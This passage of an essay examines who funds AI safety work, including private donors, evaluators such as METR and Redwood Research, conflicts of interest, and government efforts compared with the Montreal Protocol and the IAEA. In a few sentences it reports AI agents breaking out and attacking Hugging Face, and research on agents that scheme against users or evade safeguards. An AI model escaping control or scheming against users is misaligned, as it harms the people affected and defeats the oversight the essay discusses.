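Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives on a smaller scale through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Twelve people recommended where the money should go in 2025, and the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the total at $34.92 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the 89 recipients, estimates that 86% of it was for AI. The fund expects to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

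Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supports basic research. Its first AI safety program divided $10 million among 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each, according to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Its 2026 call offered up to $5 million per project, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*. Schmidt Sciences writes that one aim is to find out why models that have had a developer's safety training can still learn goals that fail in new conditions.

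Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has different priorities. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the coalition's five-year funding commitment. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first recipients, most of which got $500,000 for work in areas such as civil rights, labour, journalism and education. None of those grants is for testing frontier models. In September, Humanity AI (2026) offered a further $10 million for community-led projects on education, work and the arts. This work may do a lot of good, but counting the whole $500 million as "AI safety" funding would greatly overstate the money for severe risks.

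The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could eventually outspend all of them. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for society's ability to cope with AI's risks. It expects to invest at least $1 billion over its first year of faster giving, but that sum also covers medicine, jobs and community programmes. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience work, wrote in mid-2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. Fortune (2026) reported that in December 2025 the foundation had announced $40.5 million in grants to community nonprofits.

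The AI Safety Fund combines company and foundation money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with partners including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. It has a little over $10 million in all, which is about a sixteenth of what Coefficient Giving gave Resolution and less than the four companies could have afforded. In December 2025 it announced more than $5 million for 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Their subjects include AI-assisted cyberattacks and agents that scheme against their users (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* has the full list).

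### From a grant to a result

In October 2024, METR won a grant from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money was for developing ways to assess whether frontier models can act as autonomous agents, and for helping companies and governments run the tests.

METR carried out a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could go rogue, with all four companies taking part. METR's *Why donate?* lists the assessment among its main results. METR also reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic then gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI widened its monitoring of AI agents after METR found gaps in it.

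METR has many donors, so nobody can credit these results to one grant. But the Audacious money was its first funding on an institutional scale, and it came two years before Anthropic gave the team access. Early funding matters because a company that suddenly wants an outside evaluator can only use one that has already been built.

The other grant went to Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. Redwood was one of them, and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, took part in the investigation. Coefficient Giving presents this as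 a reason for giving more, and its staff have recommended over $70 million for Redwood over the next two years.

In this case, a research grant also ended up paying for a check on OpenAI, because researchers who study how agents escape control are the people you want to investigate an escape. But they needed OpenAI's invitation, and the company could have chosen to investigate itself instead. They also could not order it to change anything. California's Attorney General could demand documents without an invitation, but complains of getting little in reply. The invited researchers may well have seen more.

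### How the money compares with what companies spend

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, has the best recent estimate of yearly giving. These are its main figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
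| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Five smaller funders | 19 | at least 30 |
| **Total** | **554** | **about 1,780** |

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). That is about $740 for every dollar of the $554 million that donors gave to AI safety in a year.

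Both figures are rough. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses. It may count some money twice because one funder gave it to another, and it leaves out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is lower than the bulletin's, but may cover fewer kinds of grant. The companies' investment includes spending on ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. But even if donors gave twice as much and only half of the investment was for AI, the companies would still have invested about $185 for every dollar donated. Giving is expected to rise to $1.78 billion in 2026, which would still be only one dollar for every $230 the companies invested in 2025.

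This ratio rules out paying companies to hold back. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would lose 5% of it by delaying a model for several months. A donor who made up the loss would pay $500 million, or about 90% of everything donors gave in 2025, for one delay at one company. Lost sales may also be the smaller loss. In a race for a decisive lead, a careful company risks losing the lead itself, which no foundation can replace. The donor would also have to pay all the other leading developers, and pay again for the next generation of models. And once a donor was known to pay for delays, companies would have a reason to announce dangerous models they never intended to release.

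The ratio matters much less for research and checking, because evaluators can examine someone else's model without building a data centre. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress, has a new $68 million grant from Coefficient Giving over three years. That is less than $23 million a year, so the 2025 total could have supported about 24 organisations of that size.

Money does matter a little, since nonprofits hire from the same pool of people as the companies and need some of the same chips. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it supports to budget for more computing and higher salaries. But it also says that its main constraint is its own staff's time. Another billion dollars would not quickly fix that shortage. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving had to close one call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it while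 also seeking founders for projects nobody had proposed.

Philanthropists could soon have far more money to give. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to Stan. In September, that projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned share listings. It also covers all causes, not just AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much might be left for AI safety after donors decide when to sell their shares, how fast to give and what to support. Even if all $40 billion went to AI safety, it would be only a tenth of what the four companies invested in 2025.

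### Donors who own part of what they are checking

Much of this new wealth is shares in AI companies. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", so that a fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink the budgets of the people scrutinizing the company. This is a weakness, but the money also grows when the companies do, which is when scrutiny is most needed.

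A harsher criticism is that donors with a stake in an AI company can't want bad news about it. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock and that METR therefore depends on Anthropic's success. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

METR has taken some precautions. It can't accept donations given or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its more than a dozen named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. But Bass's point is about indirect ties, and some of METR's money comes through pooled funds and on the recommendation of Tallinn's fund.

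If Bass's figure is right, the incentive would be large. A finding that reduced Anthropic's value by 5% would cost Good Ventures $385 million on paper, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. But the incentive alone doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's view that its models had not crossed the threshold for automating research, though it agreed that the overall risk was low, a conclusion that favored Anthropic. A finding that threatened a major release would be a better test of METR's independence, but there hasn't been one yet. Donors could remove most of the suspicion by selling the shares.

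SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

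These are fair criticisms, and donors could address the first two by paying for more evaluators, a separate office, and rivals to METR whose staff have different social circles. But donors can't give METR any authority over Anthropic.

### Reliance on a few givers

By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025. If Tuna and Moskovitz lost interest in AI, or lost their fortune, most of the field would be in trouble within a couple of years. Epoch AI is one recipient, and its *Funders* lists five sums from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, the latest for $22.7 million.

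Relying on one giver also means relying on its judgment. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This lets it decide in 12 days and is probably the right choice for a fast-moving subject. But if a few people there wrongly decide that a line of research is hopeless, its supporters have few other places to seek funding.

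Coefficient Giving's share should fall to about 56% in 2026, because other funders are growing too. This is a limited improvement because the only big newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, so the field is replacing some of its dependence on Moskovitz with dependence on OpenAI's shares. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that AI's rising prominence has not yet produced much money from people new to the subject. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a more promising idea, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledge. Tallinn promises to match what outside donors give to a group, which gives the group a reason to look for such donors.

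### Grants that save companies money

If donors pay for METR's work at Anthropic, Anthropic doesn't have to. One can see this as charity for a company that could easily afford to pay. The same goes for research, since a company can use whatever Resolution discovers about alignment without paying for it.

How much a grant adds depends on what the company would have done without it. A company has good commercial reasons to study how to make its models follow instructions, so donors who pay for that work may be replacing company money. It has much less reason to pay for an outsider to publish an unflattering report, or for data that help everyone equally, so grants for those probably replace very little company money.

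Making companies pay their own evaluators would bring back the conflict of interest that donations avoid. As a compromise, companies can pay into a fund while someone else chooses who gets the money. OpenAI did this when it gave a grant to the Alignment Project, which a British government body runs.

The AI Safety Fund began similarly, under the independent Meridian Institute. Meridian then closed, and since 2025 the fund has been managed by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body. Its latest grantees include Apollo Research and SecureBio. Apollo now also assesses OpenAI from the inside, and SecureBio evaluates models for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either group has been lenient. But an evaluator that hopes for another grant now has to impress a body that belongs to the companies it evaluates. The foundations that put money into the fund should have insisted on a new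 independent manager.

### Unelected influence

Donors also pay for arguments about what the law should be. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its work on AI policy in Washington. Bass accuses such funders of "selling the problem" by paying for alarming journalism about AI and then selling the solution by paying for evaluators.

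Humanity AI's founders defend their giving as a counterweight to AI companies. AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence* quotes John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, as saying that the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". That is true, but the ten foundations are also a small group, and voters can't remove their trustees.

The best reply is that legislators decide what becomes law, and they also hear from companies with far more money. Funders also disagree with each other. Humanity AI's open call gives priority to projects that use open models, whereas it is hard to see how Tallinn's off-switch would work on a model that anyone can download. The risk is greater where legislators have little expertise and the same few donors pay for most of the independent experts they consult. The public should then at least be able to see who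 paid for what. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both publish lists of their grants, but Coefficient Giving's list omits some.

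## What money from groups of governments can and cannot do

In AI, money from governments mostly doesn't yet carry more authority than a foundation's grant, though in principle it could, because governments, unlike donors, can make laws. Multilateral funding, which several governments pool or coordinate, pays for research and testing that many countries can share and helps countries that lack expertise or computing power. It may soon also pay for laboratories that several countries run together. Only the shared research and testing is mainly about safety.

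### Shared research and testing

Britain leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. In the first round, the AI Security Institute awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of up to £1 million. GovConExec valued the fund at $36.3 million in February 2026 and expected a second round to open that summer. All of this money is for safety, but the total is less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

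The project also has little backing from governments outside the UK. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists three British public bodies as backers and only one foreign one, the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The other backers are companies and private funders, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that Canada's $1 million, equal to about 2% of the first round, went to four Canadian projects.

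Governments share testing methods through a network of public institutes set up in 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members have since published a document on good practice in evaluation, which should make their results easier to compare. The network coordinates its members' work but is not a fund.

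The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and leave out military uses. The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily.

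One place to contribute is the Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN fund for digital projects. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) puts its total commitments since 2023 at $8.6 million. That money also has to cover open-source software and digital public services.

The panel has still produced a preliminary report, dated 1 July 2026, in which it warned that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). By September it had also published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. A government with no AI experts of its own can use such an account. But only part of the panel's work concerns safety, because it also covers AI's opportunities and effects on society.

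### Help for countries that lack expertise or computing power

Current AI is the largest of these efforts to have started spending. Its backers launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments. France promised €100 million, and Inquirer's *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* also names Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria as government funders. Google and several foundations joined them.

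The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reports that Current AI's first grants, in mid-2026, came to $3.2 million for four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That is 0.8% of the $400 million committed, though Current AI has also spent money on its own projects, such as an offline device that works in 22 Indian languages. Most of the work is on languages and open tools. One of the grants' purposes, tools for auditing AI systems, is somewhat relevant to safety, but counting the $400 million as safety funding would be a mistake.

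The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would be much bigger. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) suggests an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help the least prepared countries get basic skills, computing power, data and models over two to four years. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund could help safety indirectly, because a country with some experts can write better rules, but the fund's main purpose is economic development.

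The report proposes several ways to raise the money. Technology platforms could voluntarily contribute between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require at least $6 trillion of transactions. Another proposal is to issue bonds like those that pay for vaccines in poor countries. Governments promise payments over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those promises, and the vaccine programme gets the money immediately. Investors buy the bonds because the governments' promises are legally binding.

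In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he was still promising to set out his proposals on capacity "soon" (United Nations, 2026).

| Effort | Money promised | Status in 2026 | How much is for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | About £27 million | First round awarded | All of it |
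| Network of institutes | No common fund; members pay for their own institutes | Active under a new name | Most of the work |
| UN scientific panel | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Preliminary report published | Part |
| Current AI | More than $400 million | First grants of $3.2 million | Little |
| Global Fund for AI | None yet; the target is $3 billion | Still a proposal | Little, and indirectly |

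### Laboratories that several countries run together

Seven European countries launched a joint laboratory in Paris in early December 2026. It will be a nonprofit that combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. Most of the money is therefore private.

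Its purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle-sized power can match the United States or China alone, but that several can keep some real choice by pooling their resources. Even as a group, they start far behind. If the €1 billion has to last five years, each year's share is about what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invested every five hours in 2025.

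A joint laboratory could help safety by studying other developers' models or by inventing safeguards that anyone can use. If it builds frontier models itself, it adds a competitor, which makes corner-cutting more likely in the race models described earlier. It would end the race only if its members, and every other country with a frontier developer, agreed not to allow rival projects. That would take a treaty, which would do more to end the race than the laboratory itself.

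People who want a joint AI laboratory often point to CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments have funded under a treaty since 1954. CERN is a good model for sharing expensive equipment, but it doesn't show how to achieve restraint, because no company has competed with it to sell the results.

### How the Montreal Protocol pays for compliance

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It gave poorer countries that used little of these chemicals about ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out at first, partly because the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined the treaty within about two years.

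The fund works like this:

1. Richer countries agree on a budget every three years and divide it roughly as they divide the UN's costs. For 2024 to 2026 they agreed on $965 million.
2. A poorer country draws up a plan for cutting its use of a chemical, usually with help from a body such as the World Bank or the UN Development Programme.
3. A committee with seven members from richer countries and seven from poorer ones decides whether to approve the plan.
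4. The fund pays only the extra cost of complying. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $1 million and the new equipment saves $200,000, the fund pays $800,000.
5. For longer plans, the money comes in instalments. Before each one, the country has to show that it has stayed within its agreed limits, and the committee can cut the payment if it hasn't.

The treaty sets the limits, and members also restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stay out, so a country that refused the money and ignored the limits would lose some of that trade. The treaty also acknowledges that poorer countries' ability to comply will depend on getting the money. Fewer countries would have accepted the limits without the fund. But if there had been no limits, countries could have used the fund's money to build new factories and gone on using CFCs in the old ones.

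An AI fund on this model would need a treaty first. It could then pay for testing centres in countries that have none, or for better security at a small developer. It would not help much with the leading developers, which are in the richest countries and hardly need aid. The extra cost would also be much harder to calculate than the cost of a new factory line, because nobody knows how much a company loses by falling three months behind in a race for a decisive lead.

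### How the nuclear agency pays for inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly diverting material to weapons. Its authority comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must sign an inspection agreement with the agency.

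Under that agreement, a country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors visit, count and measure the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras. They then compare their findings with the declaration. If the two don't match and the country can't explain why, the agency's board can declare a breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Most of the money comes from the IAEA's regular budget, to which every member must contribute an amount based largely on national income. Some members give extra. A country under inspection can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023, but the agency then proposes others. The country can't hire its own inspectors, whereas the companies that signed the White House Accord hire their own auditors.

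North Korea's case shows what money for inspections can and cannot do. In 1992, samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The inspections had worked, but North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced soon afterwards that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A bigger inspection budget would not have stopped it, because by then no other government was able or willing to make it comply.

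The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons accept inspections only where they choose to. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would leave out the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are.

### What pooled money could do for AI safety

Money from groups of governments is better at producing knowledge than at the other four jobs in a system of safety rules, as the Alignment Project and the UN panel show. It is more likely than a private grant to turn a draft standard into a rule, because the governments that pay for the draft can also adopt it. For example, the network's members could all require the testing methods they have agreed on, though so far those methods are only advice.

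Governments can pool money to pay for the skilled people needed to check whether companies keep their commitments. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. A shared testing centre would reduce that dependence for countries that can't afford their own. The centre would still need access to the models, and companies in most countries can refuse to give it.

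Covering the cost of restraint looks no more realistic for governments than for donors. The earlier example put the cost of one delay at $500 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. At that rate, the full $3 billion the UN wants would pay for six delays. Taxpayers would also reasonably ask why they should compensate some of the richest companies in the world for not releasing something dangerous.

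Governments could attach conditions to money or computing time, for example by giving a developer time on a public supercomputer only if it accepts outside tests. Such conditions would influence developers that need the help but would have no effect on OpenAI or Google.

Governments need a law or a treaty to compel companies. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway led a call for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters, and Komaitis later put the number above 30. The signatories also want to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

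Such an institution would be the nearest thing to an IAEA for AI, but so far there is only a request to explore the idea. Komaitis would rather connect many expert bodies, each with its own job, the way the internet's technical organisations are connected. His plan would be easier to start and harder for one government to block, but less able to compel companies. Internet standards spread largely because they were useful to the people who adopted them, and a safety rule often isn't useful to the company that has to follow it.

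### Compared with private grants

Governments have a better claim than private donors to represent the people AI affects. Members of the UN panel must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and donations must be public. These rules address some of the complaints about donors who own shares in the companies their grantees check. The Alignment Project addresses those complaints less well because it takes money from Anthropic.

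Governments can also reach countries that private safety funders mostly ignore, such as Kenya, which belongs to the testing network. This helps more with responding to a catastrophe than with preventing one, because few countries have a frontier developer to regulate, but any country can suffer an attack and need experts who understand it.

Staying power is a more doubtful advantage of this money. The Multilateral Fund has lasted since 1991 and the IAEA since 1957, but both are backed by treaties and have a formula for who pays. The AI efforts rely mostly on voluntary money. Even compulsory UN dues are not dependable, since Guterres has complained that members don't always pay them in full and on time. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* argues that the panel needs predictable money to be credible and notes that the UN has been making large staff cuts.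 The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027.

Private donors are much faster than groups of governments and can approve a large grant within days. A UN advisory body recommended the global fund in September 2024, and it was still a proposal nearly two years later. Some of the UN's delay comes from consulting the countries the money is meant to help, which a private donor can skip, but two years is a long time when new models come out every few months.

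The safety work also depends heavily on Britain, which runs the Alignment Project, coordinates the testing network and supplies much of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. All three could suffer if the British government lost interest. The UN has a similar problem with the United States, which is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget and doesn't want the UN to govern AI. At a Security Council meeting in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

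China is building its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Cambodia's prime minister called for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Poorer countries may soon be able to choose between Chinese and Western help, which would give each side a reason to attach fewer safety conditions to its offer.

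The split also affects safety work. The testing network includes the United States but not China, while the list of governments and organisations that Bengio and colleagues credit with nominating expert advisers includes China but not the United States. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in 2026. That deal involves the two governments with authority over nearly all the frontier developers, and none of the funds has involved both.
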